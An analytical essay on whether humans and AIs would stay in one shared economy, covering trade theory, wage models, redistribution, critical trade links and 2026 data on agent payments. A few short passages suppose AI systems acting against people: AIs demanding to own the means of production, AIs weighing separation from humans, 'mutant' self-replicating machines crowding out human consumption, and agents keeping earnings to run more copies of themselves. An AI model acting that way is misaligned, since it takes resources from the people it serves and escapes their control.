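The historical cases are a reasonable guide to who loses most from a break, since a party with few alternatives is vulnerable whether its partners are human or not. They are less useful for predicting the size of the losses, because countries can usually find other trading partners, while humans and AIs that stopped trading with each other would have no neutral third group to buy from. Thailand, for example, used to get about half its energy imports from the Middle East, and according to 24 Chasa it found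 other suppliers in West Africa and Latin America within seven or eight months.

People also couldn't move to the more prosperous side, as they could within West Germany. If friction rather than a law caused the separation, no legislature could vote to end it, as Congress did with the embargo.

Countries that separate also usually keep their own land. Japan and the United States could both feed themselves while they were closed to trade. Humans and AIs would use the same land and power stations, so if they separated, humans could lose the land and power stations as well as the trade.

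The biggest difference from past separations is probably how fast one side could grow. Suppose humans and AIs each spend $100 a year, including $40 on the other's products. With an elasticity of 5, separation would cost each side 9.7% of its income. If the AI economy then doubles every year while the trade between them stays at $40, separating after five years would cost the AIs only 0.25%, while humans would still lose 9.7%. An estimate of how much AIs depend on humans could therefore be badly out of date after two or three years, whereas the German border cities were still adjusting after 30.

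## Checking whether growth reaches everyone

If the AI side of the economy grows much faster than the human side, the total will rise, but humans may get little of the increase. Gray's phrase "on net" could mean that the winners gain more than the losers lose, or that each actor gains more than it loses. Trade theory gives good reasons to expect a total gain, but it doesn't imply that any particular group of humans, or even humans as a whole, will share in it.

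### How a partner's growth can make a country poorer

Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) works through an example with two countries, two goods and no lasting unemployment. The United States has 100 workers, who can each make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the quantities of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

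Without trade, each country divides its workforce evenly between the two goods, so Americans have 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2. American income is the square root of 100 × 25, which is 50, or 0.5 per worker. With trade, the United States makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 units of good 2, and each country consumes 100 of both. American income doubles to 1.0 per worker. Samuelson then asks what happens if China gets better at making one of the goods.

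| | American income per worker | Chinese income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| China becomes 4 times better at good 2, its own export | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| China becomes 16 times better at good 1, the American export | 0.5 | 0.20 |

China gains equally from either improvement. Americans gain when their imports become cheaper, but they lose all their gains from trade when China catches up in the good they sell. Both countries then give up four units of good 1 to make one unit of good 2, so neither has a reason to trade, as in the earlier example of reports and repairs. Total real income in the two countries still rises, from 200 to 250.

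This kind of harm can occur even when trade grows, so a fall in trade isn't a reliable sign of it. Samuelson also considers a third good, which both countries at first make for themselves. If China gets just good enough at making it to supply both countries, trade increases, but Americans are permanently worse off. They have to export more of good 1 to pay for the new imports, and the extra exports lower its price.

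Growth can even hurt the country that grows, which the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called immiserising growth. If China makes four times as much of its export and buyers don't want much more of it, the price can fall so far that China ends up poorer. AIs could make themselves poorer in the same way by selling human customers far more of one service, and the customers would benefit from the lower price.

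Samuelson's example shows only that a loss is possible. According to Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014), Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested the idea in a model of 75 countries. They compared equal growth in all Chinese industries with uneven growth that brought every industry equally close to the world's best. Most countries, including the United States, gained more from the uneven growth. Many countries already had strengths similar to China's, so uneven growth made China less like them and therefore a more useful trading partner.

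This is less reassuring for humans and AIs, because there may be no other large group of traders for AIs to differ from. Developers also tend to aim for the harmful kind of improvement. The economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise optimistic about human work, points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that developers look for things people would pay for and try to get AI to do them. Humans usually do these things for a living already.

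But the loss may not last. *Can Productivity Progress in China hurt the US?* extends Samuelson's example to three goods and concludes that continued growth in one country is likely to benefit all its trading partners in the long run. Even in the two-good example, if China became another four times better at good 1, Americans could switch entirely to good 2, sell half of it at a much higher price, and earn 1.0 per worker again. Humans could recover in the same way if AIs kept improving faster at some tasks than at others and people could move into the work where AIs had improved least.

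Samuelson thought that a democracy that blocked imports to defend itself would often only hurt itself further.

### Winners and losers inside one country

A country can gain from trade while some of its people lose a great deal. If cheaper imports save 100 households $500 each and eliminate one worker's $30,000 job, the net gain is $20,000, but the worker is much worse off.

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports from the 1990s. They compared American local labour markets that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. The more exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs, and people there were slow to find other work or move away. They later found that many of these areas still hadn't recovered years after the shock levelled off.

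These comparisons measure how exposed areas did relative to other areas. On their own, they can't show whether the whole country gained or lost, so they are compatible with the national gains in di Giovanni and colleagues' model. On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith takes the China shock as evidence that people and companies adapt less smoothly than economic models usually assume. He imagines AI taking over doctors' work and humans becoming the better choice again ten years later, after medical schools have shrivelled.

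In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) expect AI to divide workers too. In their model, some workers do tasks that AI can take over, such as translation or routine coding. Others help build AI, and a third group, such as doctors and teachers, uses AI but can't be replaced by it. As AI improves, total output rises, but replaceable workers' pay falls because they compete with an AI service that keeps getting cheaper. Doctors' and teachers' pay grows in line with output, and AI builders' pay grows faster.

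### What humans earn when computers can do any job

Jackson and Kanik assume that AI can't do some human work, whereas Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that it eventually can. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power (compute). A job may still go to a human if doing it with computers would use too much compute. He also assumes that the world's compute grows without limit.

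Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, expands or becomes extremely valuable. It can grow without more supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance. He shows that computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, a worker who competes with them is worth the compute that she saves. If replacing her takes α units of compute, and an extra unit adds A to output, her wage is

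w = A × α

A worker who can do several jobs chooses the one that would take the most compute to replace her in. People in supplementary work that computers don't do earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each takes one unit of compute, and each unit adds $50,000 to output.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
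|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The workers in this example don't become poorer, but they get nothing from a fiftyfold increase in output. As compute keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero.

Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay would be no lower than before AGI. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. If they could produce more there than they contribute to the AGI economy, they would already be doing so in a competitive market. Particular workers can still lose, because the argument applies only to total pay. Someone with a rare and essential skill earns extra for it, but loses that extra once computers can do all her tasks. If compute is already plentiful by then, her pay can drop suddenly.

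When AI also does scientific research in Restrepo's model, technology keeps improving and each unit of compute produces more. The model's output equation then implies that wages also rise, but more slowly than the economy, so labour's share still goes to zero.

The world may be a long way from this outcome. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 calculations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, the world's 8 billion brains together have about 80,000 times the capacity of its computers. But AI may need much less compute than a brain for many jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient models.

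Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that AI could do for $100,000 this year would cost about $7,700 next year, and a human who did only the same work couldn't charge much more. In Restrepo's model, wages settle only once the compute AI needs for each job stops falling, so pay in some jobs could fall a long way first.

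*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, can take far more compute than mathematics or logic. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough compute, humans could keep doing them for a long time and labour would keep a real share of output. That share would stay positive forever only if compute stopped growing or some of these tasks were impossible to automate.

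*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but automation also leaves humans with fewer tasks. Suppose saving can expand capital by at most 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so one task is a poor replacement for another. The model's formulas then give these long-run results:

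| Rate of automation per year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 8% | 4% |
| Above 10% | 0% |

Workers benefit from faster automation up to a point, but beyond that point their pay grows more slowly and then stops growing. Labour's share of income falls to zero only in the fastest case.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI) that human pay could fall below what a person needs to survive. He imagines AGIs that can replace humans in every job, so building more of them affects wages like a huge increase in the number of workers. If factories and roads don't keep up, each extra worker adds less to output, and competition pushes wages down.

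AGIs could also help build factories and roads, so Barnett considers inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. He writes output as

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

where L is labour (human and AGI), K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Doubling only labour and capital less than doubles it, and wages fall.

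Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21%. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve, but doubling technology would cancel the fall. Scarce land therefore isn't enough to make people destitute if technology keeps improving quickly.

Barnett accepts this and thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. His pessimism about the long run depends on technology eventually reaching physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, further growth in the number of AGIs would push wages down again.

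Before the Industrial Revolution, the cost of keeping people alive set a long-run minimum for wages. If pay fell below it, people died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. This minimum would no longer hold if AGIs could do the same work. Employers would compare a human's wage with the cost of running an AGI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his personal guesses rather than results from the model. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government payments or charity instead of wages.

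Restrepo agrees that his guarantee for workers can fail if land or another resource is scarce, because workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete for it. He adds that the combined income from wages and these scarce resources would still rise. Landowners could thus gain at workers' expense, and someone who rented a home and lived on a wage could be in serious trouble even if humans as a group were richer.

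### Whether limited computing power protects wages

Smith argues that human work could remain plentiful and well paid even if AI became better at everything. He says compute will always be limited, and humans don't use any to do their work. In his example, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI doctor produces five times as much value as the human, but using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human should see the patient. Smith adds that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

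The example depends on how much the engineering is worth. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth only $50 in its best remaining use. An AI appointment then costs $50. If it does as much good as five appointments with a human doctor, nobody has a reason to pay the doctor more than $10 per appointment.

Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, so demand for AI rises and its most productive uses become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, if compute limits automation, the value of each unit of compute instead falls as compute grows and then levels off. Better technology could raise that value again, so Smith may be right about some periods of rapid progress. But adding compute doesn't by itself raise its value, and the falling cost of AI performance suggests that humans can't count on compute becoming more valuable to keep their pay up.

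Smith and Barnett agree more than their titles suggest, because Smith also thinks wages could collapse if AIs and humans competed for the same scarce inputs. He gives the example of horses, which were still better at pulling things than at anything else when motor vehicles arrived. But horses needed stables on valuable urban land and people to look after them, so owners put the land and time to other uses. AI owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food.

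The main disagreement is over what will limit the number of AIs. Smith thinks the limit may be chip factories, whose cost has tended to double every four years. Humans don't need chip factories to live, so a shortage of them would limit AI without making food or housing more expensive. Barnett expects land and energy to be the limits in the long run, and humans need both. Both could be right, with chips scarce for some years and land or energy scarce later.

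To judge a particular case, it helps to ask what is holding back the next data centre. Smith's argument has some force if the limit is advanced chips, while Barnett's is stronger if it is electricity or land. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the energy and land that humans need.

### Everyone employed, on lower pay

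Humans could all keep their jobs and still earn much less. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example with 14 workers: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the writers have the opposite scores. The coordinators score 1 at both tasks but help larger teams work together. Both skills are essential, so a mixed team does much better than anyone working alone.

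Imas and colleagues then add "minimal AGI", an AI that at least matches the average human working alone. Firms can run as many copies as they like at a cost of 1 each. Well-matched human teams are still worth employing, and all 14 people keep their jobs. But firms use AI to produce more, which lowers the price of what the human teams sell.

| | Pay before AI | Pay with minimal AGI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
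| Coders and writers | 4.15 | 2.90 | −30% |
| Coordinators | 2.41 | 1.30 | −46% |

These results come from one illustrative scenario, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios aren't forecasts. Still, the example shows why the employment rate is a poor test of whether growth reaches workers. Everyone in the scenario stays in work partly because the alternative to a job is worth only 0.25.

Restrepo measures pay by how much output it can buy, so the result that total pay doesn't fall can hold even though the 14 workers' combined pay in the example drops by almost a third. If the human teams produce about as much as before, their product's price must also have fallen by almost a third, so as a group the workers can still afford about as much of it. They are worse off if they want to spend their pay on something that hasn't become cheaper, such as rent.

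### Workers, owners and consumers

Most people earn a wage, buy things and own at least a little property, so growth affects them in several ways. Suppose a worker's pay falls by a third. Half her spending goes on goods that AI makes 50% cheaper, and the other half goes on housing and energy, which become 20% more expensive. Her old purchases now cost 85% as much as before, which makes up for part of her pay cut, but on 67% of her old pay she can still afford only about 78% of them.

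If she owns shares in AI firms or land near a data centre, she could still come out ahead. A person gains from growth if

change in wages + change in income from property + transfers received − taxes paid > change in the cost of what they buy

where the cost is that of their old purchases and "taxes" means any new ones. "On net" becomes "for each" only if this holds for every person. It could hold without redistribution if everyone owned enough of the property that gained value, but a worker whose pay fell by $20,000 would need $400,000 in shares that paid 5% a year to replace it. Most people would therefore need a public fund or direct payments.

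How much redistribution is needed depends on the aim. Suppose an economy produces $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. AI then raises output, but total wages fall to $30 and prices stay the same.

| Total output | Owners' income before tax | Tax on owners that restores workers to $60 | Tax on owners that restores workers' 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $170 | 18% | 53% |
| $1,000 | $970 | 3% | 59% |

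As output grows, it becomes easier to keep workers from getting poorer, but not to preserve their share of the economy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers whose labour has lost value a "small sliver" of AGI's output. This could be enough to prevent losses, but owners would still get nearly all the growth.

Jackson and Kanik find a similar difference when the money comes from better-paid workers. To keep replaceable workers' consumption at its old level, the tax rate has to rise at first but can later fall. For everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. The calculation assumes people don't work less when taxes go up, so it probably makes redistribution look easier than it would be in practice.

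If one firm has a monopoly on AI, replaceable workers' pay falls less, because the firm charges more and sells less AI. But output is lower, so there is less to share. Early on, a tax on the firm's profits wouldn't raise enough to compensate workers. Governments would also need to tax AI builders' wages until profits had grown enough to fund the compensation alone.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. A public fund may have an advantage over a one-time gift of shares, because people could sell their shares or fall behind those who save more. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* discusses a warning that without a global, highly progressive tax on capital, almost everything could eventually belong to the families who were richest when AI replaced labour.

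All these arrangements depend on the income from AI going to humans, or at least on human governments being able to tax it. Smith worries that AIs might one day successfully demand to own the means of production. The economy could then grow enormously without raising any human's dividends, and governments that wanted to pay for a universal income would have to tax the AIs.

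## Finding which trading links are heaviest and which are critical

Gray's second reason for expecting a single economy is that the most important trading links may involve humans. A link can be important because it is heavy (a lot of value passes through it) or because it is critical (other trade would stop without it). Links between humans and AIs could be heavy even if the AIs could easily replace each of them.

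### Estimating how heavy each kind of link would be

Economists usually predict trade between two countries with the gravity model, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen popularised in the 1960s. It resembles Newton's law of gravitation:

trade = G × (size of one economy × size of the other) ÷ friction between them

Researchers estimate the constant G from data. If both economies double in size, trade between them quadruples. The model fits trade between countries well, usually with distance as a measure of friction, but nobody has the data to fit it to trade between humans and AIs, so the numbers that follow are only an illustration.

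Suppose AIs make a fraction *a* of all output, humans make the rest, and everyone trades at random. Each side of a trade is then an AI with probability *a*, so AI-AI links make up *a*² of all trade. Human-AI links make up 2*a*(1 − *a*), since either the human or the AI can be the seller. Human-human links make up the remaining (1 − *a*)².

| AIs' share of output | Human-human links | Human-AI links | AI-AI links |
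|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

Human-AI links outweigh AI-AI links when 2a(1 − a) is greater than a², which is true as long as a is below 2/3.

Friction lowers that limit. If it cuts human-AI trade to a fraction f of what it would otherwise be, human-AI links are heavier only while

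a < 2f / (1 + 2f)

The limit is 1/2 if friction halves human-AI trade, and 1/6 if friction cuts it to a tenth. The limit depends only on how human-AI trade compares with AI-AI trade, so it would also fall to 1/6 if easier dealings between AIs increased AI-AI trade tenfold. James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop estimated in *Gravity with Gravitas* (2003) that national borders reduce trade between rich countries by 20% to 50%. Friction of that size would put the limit between 62% and 50%.

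A fast-growing AI economy could pass these limits quickly. If AIs start out making a tenth of output and double their production every year while humans' stays the same, their share reaches one-sixth in about ten months and two-thirds in a little over four years.

Even past the limit, where Gray's comparison fails, AIs can still have a real reason to trade with humans. At the limit, they do a third of their buying from humans, whatever the friction. With a trade elasticity of 5, the formula for the loss from autarky implies that separation would reduce their income by about 8%, close to the most that Japan could have gained by opening. If AIs made 90% of output and there were no extra friction, they would buy a tenth of their goods from humans, and separation would reduce their income by about 2%.

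It can also hold when humans have little to lose. If friction cuts human-AI trade to a tenth and AIs make a sixth of output, humans spend only 2% of their money on AI products and would lose 0.4% of their income by separating. To measure how much humans depend on AIs, one has to compare human-AI links with human-human links, because comparing human-AI links with AI-AI links measures how much AIs depend on humans.

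Trade isn't random. AIs need chips and electricity but have no obvious use for haircuts. As with the autarky formula, even a small total can include an input that is hard to replace.

### Why a light link can be critical

Suppose an AI-run factory sells $1 million of medicine a day, and the law requires a human pharmacist to approve each batch. The factory pays the pharmacist $200,000 a year. It also pays human advertising writers $20 million a year, though an AI could take over their work tomorrow. The link to the writers is 100 times as heavy, but the link to the pharmacist is critical because all sales would stop without it.

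A rough measure of how critical a link is would be

trade lost = value of the trade that stops each day × days until someone restores it

If the factory needs 30 days to replace this pharmacist, it loses $30 million in sales, compared with $1 million if it finds someone by the next day. One pharmacist may be easy to replace even though the factory can't do without pharmacists, so AIs' dependence on humans should be judged by how long it would take to replace everyone in the role.

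Trading links between humans can also be critical to AIs. A data centre may buy electricity from a power company that relies on human repair crews. The link between the company and its crews has no AI on either side, but the data centre would lose power without it. The crews also need doctors, food and people to train their successors, so AIs could depend indirectly on a large part of the human economy.

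AIs don't depend on all trade between humans. When a couple hires a wedding singer, for example, they form a human-human link that no AI needs. To find out whether a human-human link ties AIs to the shared economy, one can trace whether what passes through it eventually reaches something an AI buys. If it doesn't, cutting the link would hurt only humans. In the random-trade example, human-human links make up 81% of all trade when AIs make 10% of output. Those links would keep humans trading with each other, but their weight alone would give AIs no reason to stay.

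AIs can also stop depending on a long chain of trading links all at once. If robots take over power-line repair, AIs no longer need the human crews who do it now or anyone who supports those crews, unless the AIs buy something else from them.

### Services that people want from a human

Some services are worth more because a human provides them. People still watch human chess players, though computers overtook them decades ago, and many parents would want a human to look after their children even if a robot were just as safe. Alex Imas, one of the economists behind the earlier example of coders and writers, calls these relational goods. He expects them to take a growing share of spending once AI makes most other things cheap.

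History gives this some support. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri found in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2021) that rising incomes explain most of economies' shift from farming towards services. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends 20% of it on services it wants a human to provide. If its income doubles and the share rises to 30%, its spending on those services triples, from $10,000 to $30,000.

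But the services in such studies include banking, insurance and software, which AI can supply. The finding is about what richer people buy, and they may not care who provides it. The effect of income also works in reverse, so if AI halves the household's income and the share falls to 15%, the household spends only $3,750. Tastes may change too, since children who grow up with AI tutors may see nothing special in a human one. Many customers might also accept an AI therapist or fitness coach that was worse than a human but far cheaper.

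Even if demand for human-provided services lasts, it mostly creates links between humans. When trade balances, humans as a group can pay AIs only with what they sell to AIs. The money that nannies and musicians earn from other humans therefore gives AI firms a reason to trade with them only if humans also sell something AIs want. Human-provided services could keep nearly everyone in work without doing much to keep the human and AI economies connected.

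### Legal authority

AIs have no legal personality, so a person or company has to hold the bank account, sign the lease and answer for the deal in court. If AIs can't trade securely without that backing, even links between AIs depend on a human somewhere. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a software developer puts digital dollars into an AI agent's wallet, and the agent then spends them without asking about each purchase. Thousands of later transactions depend on that one deposit.

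People who control what is for sale can also refuse to deal with an agent, even a heavily used one. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its shopping site. Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday on the network of online stores covered by Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026).

Small payments already work with very little law, however. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) looks at x402, a system in which a program asks for an online service, receives a price and pays with digital dollars. No human approves the payment, and most participants don't use the public registries in which someone can claim to own an agent. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong after passing through several agents. A trader can accept that risk on a five-cent payment but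 probably not on a ten-year electricity contract, so courts are more likely to be critical for large deals than for small ones.

One person's signature can cover a million trades, so AIs might need very few people to provide legal authority. A single country that let AIs own companies could also give them a way around other countries' rules. Human legal authority is therefore a critical link only as long as governments require it and can enforce that requirement.

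### Physical work

AIs run on computers that humans build, house, power and repair. This is probably the clearest case of a critical link today, because AIs would eventually stop running if this work stopped. AIs therefore also depend on many links between humans, such as the training of electricians and the supply of spare parts.

The obvious objection is that robots may learn to do this work. By the fixed-cost argument, humans will keep some physical jobs for a long time, such as making violins or restoring old furniture, because there is too little demand to pay for designing a robot. But AIs don't need violins, and little other trade usually depends on a job that few customers want. Repairing an unusual machine in a chip factory could be an exception, though builders could redesign the factory to suit existing robots.

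Physical work therefore gives humans the most leverage over AIs now, but that leverage may be temporary. Demand for human company could last much longer, but company is what AIs need least from humans.

### Who buys what AIs produce

There is little data on who buys from AIs. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable worldwide data don't yet exist on the tasks firms delegate to AI or on trade settled by software protocols.

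In a breakdown of OpenAI's largest users by industry, the consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners puts copilots and agents at 29%, and infrastructure and what it calls enablement at 26%. More than half of these heavy users therefore appear to be building AI products or the systems behind them, so they buy AI output to produce more AI output. The breakdown covers only one supplier's biggest users and leaves out the many people who pay for a chatbot themselves.

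Nearly all buyers of AI services are still people or companies that people run. When a manager at one firm signs a contract for AI services with a manager at another, the trading link is human-human, even though an AI does the work. AI companies' large revenues are therefore poor evidence of how much AIs trade, and the payments AI agents make are better evidence.

### What agents spend in shops

Estimates of shopping by AI agents differ partly because they measure different things. Forter separates visits that AI assistants send to a store, sales that AI influenced in any way, and orders that an agent placed itself. Orders placed by agents are by far the smallest category. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports an estimate that Amazon's AI assistant added $12 billion of sales in a year, or 2% of Amazon's business, but that assistant mainly helps people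 choose what to buy.

The consultancy Bain estimated that AI agents make 0.4% of the world's online purchases and account for 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, Digiday reports.

Agents placed $20 million of orders through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025. Comparing the two figures understates agents' share of those payments, because Link carries only some of the agent purchases that Stripe handles.

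Bain's figures imply that an agent's average purchase is worth half as much as an ordinary one, but on Forter's network the average agent order was $218, against $98 when people bought directly. Agents on Forter's network also book travel, at an average of $509, and its merchants may not be typical of the world's online stores. Converting a share of orders into a share of value is unwise without knowing which stores the figure covers.

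Most people don't want to hand over the final decision. Wahba cites a survey in which 54% of American adults had used AI for some part of their shopping, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. In another survey, reported by Digiday, 67% said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. This makes some trading links hard to classify. A person who approves every order is still making the decision, and the agent is closer to a tool, but if the person only sets a spending limit, as Walmart allows at $50, $100 or $200, the agent decides what to buy within it.

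These numbers are small but changing quickly. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the Black Friday period as in the previous year's peak season.

### What agents pay other software

Agents also make tiny payments for data, computing power and help from other AI models. These payments are the closest thing to observable AI-AI trade, because systems such as x402 record them on public blockchains. Grigera Naón reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

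Many payments in such counts aren't real trade. Some are developers' tests, and others are wash trades, in which traders pay themselves to make a service look busy. The research firm Four Pillars reports that a filter flagged about 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, describes a 30-day period with a reported volume of $24 million. Only $3 million appeared on blockchains, and $1.6 million was left after analysts removed wash trades.

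Hodge, who works for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, goes further and tries to separate agents from ordinary automatic programs. He first removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. His looser test for an agent requires small payments of varying amounts. His stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller.

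The table compares his results with Visa's and with a count by the data firm Allium, reported in Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

| Estimate | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge, everything since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after removing suspect trade | – | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, payments that look like an agent's | – | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |
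| Visa, May 2025 to April 2026, without known wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Allium in Coin-Turk, third quarter of 2026 | 68.3 million | $3.7 million |

Hodge acknowledges that his lowest figures may be too low. His tests exclude any agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price, because it looks like a simple script. But even his full total of $52.7 million is tiny for 16 months of trade, and much of it isn't strictly AI-AI trade, because a person often sets the seller's price and the program that collects the money makes no decisions.

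### Counting transactions, value or final demand

Software already seems to trade mostly with software, measured by number of transactions. Allium counted 68.3 million blockchain payments in three months. Agent orders through Link totaled $20 million over the Black Friday weekend, which would be about 92,000 orders if they averaged $218, as on Forter's network. On that estimate, there were more than 700 blockchain payments for every Link order.

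Measuring value reverses the result. Those four days of shopping were worth more than five times as much as the three months of blockchain payments. The $1.44 billion forecast for a year of American agent purchases would be about 100 times the value of a year of blockchain payments at the third-quarter rate. The comparison is rough because it compares a forecast for one country with a worldwide figure for one kind of payment. Still, it suggests that human-AI links are far heavier than AI-AI links at the end of 2026, as Gray's second reason requires.

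Measuring final demand, meaning purchases for the buyer's own use, gives a third answer. Suppose a person pays an AI research service $100 for a report. The service pays another AI $60 for analysis, and that AI makes 5,000 one-cent purchases of data from other AIs.

| What one counts | Human-AI | AI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1 | 5,001 |
| Value | $100 | $110 |
| Final demand | $100 | $0 |

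Links between AIs account for 99.98% of the transactions and just over half of the value, but none of this trade would happen if the person didn't want a report. The blockchain payments Grigera Naón describes are similar, because developers give agents a budget for tasks that somebody wants done.

Counting an agent's purchases as human demand assumes that the agent buys what the human wants. Wahba reports a test in which Visa sent each of 22 agents on 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that random mistakes by many small buyers would mostly cancel out, but that a shared bias could push prices away from what people value. Producers would then respond to the agents' errors.

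Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme case from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy for each machine used, and the market can't perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. The mutants spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers failing to spot the mutants, so better inspection could prevent it. But output and trade in such an economy could look healthy long after it had stopped producing anything for people.

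A useful test for any large flow of AI-AI trade is whether it would continue if no human were going to pay for or use the result. In late 2026, very little AI-AI trade would. That could change if agents began keeping their earnings and spending them on running more copies of themselves, because AIs would then be a source of final demand.

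## Comparing the cost of dealing with humans and with AIs

A trade that would benefit both sides still won't happen if arranging it costs more than they would gain. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, examines the common claim that powerful AIs wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. People who say this usually mean that ants have nothing to offer, but Grace thinks ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects or looking for leaks inside walls.

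She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, so a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Based on these guesses, the ants look cheaper than a human cleaner, who costs about $35 an hour.

Trading sugar for ants' work fails because nobody can tell the ants what to do or that they would get sugar for doing it. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple deal, such as ants leaving a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would help both sides.

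AIs and humans can talk to each other, so Grace concludes that humans won't become useless to AIs in the way ants are useless to humans. She also accepts that AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans do, whereas ants can do things that humans can't. This difference matters once AIs can hire each other, because a talking ant colony that charged $5 to clean a cafeteria would get no work if a robot did it for $4. Communication makes trade possible, but AIs will hire humans only if dealing with them costs little enough compared with dealing with another AI.

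### What each kind of link costs

Friction has several parts, and no kind of link is cheapest on all of them. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Part of the trade | Human-human | Human-AI | AI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Slow, helped by reputation | Faster if the AI searches | Very fast, but agents may flood each other with offers |
| Explaining the work | Shared experience helps | The AI may misread what the person wants | Easy between copies, harder between different systems |
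| Checking the result | Slow but familiar | Slow when a human checks | Fast, but both sides may miss the same errors |
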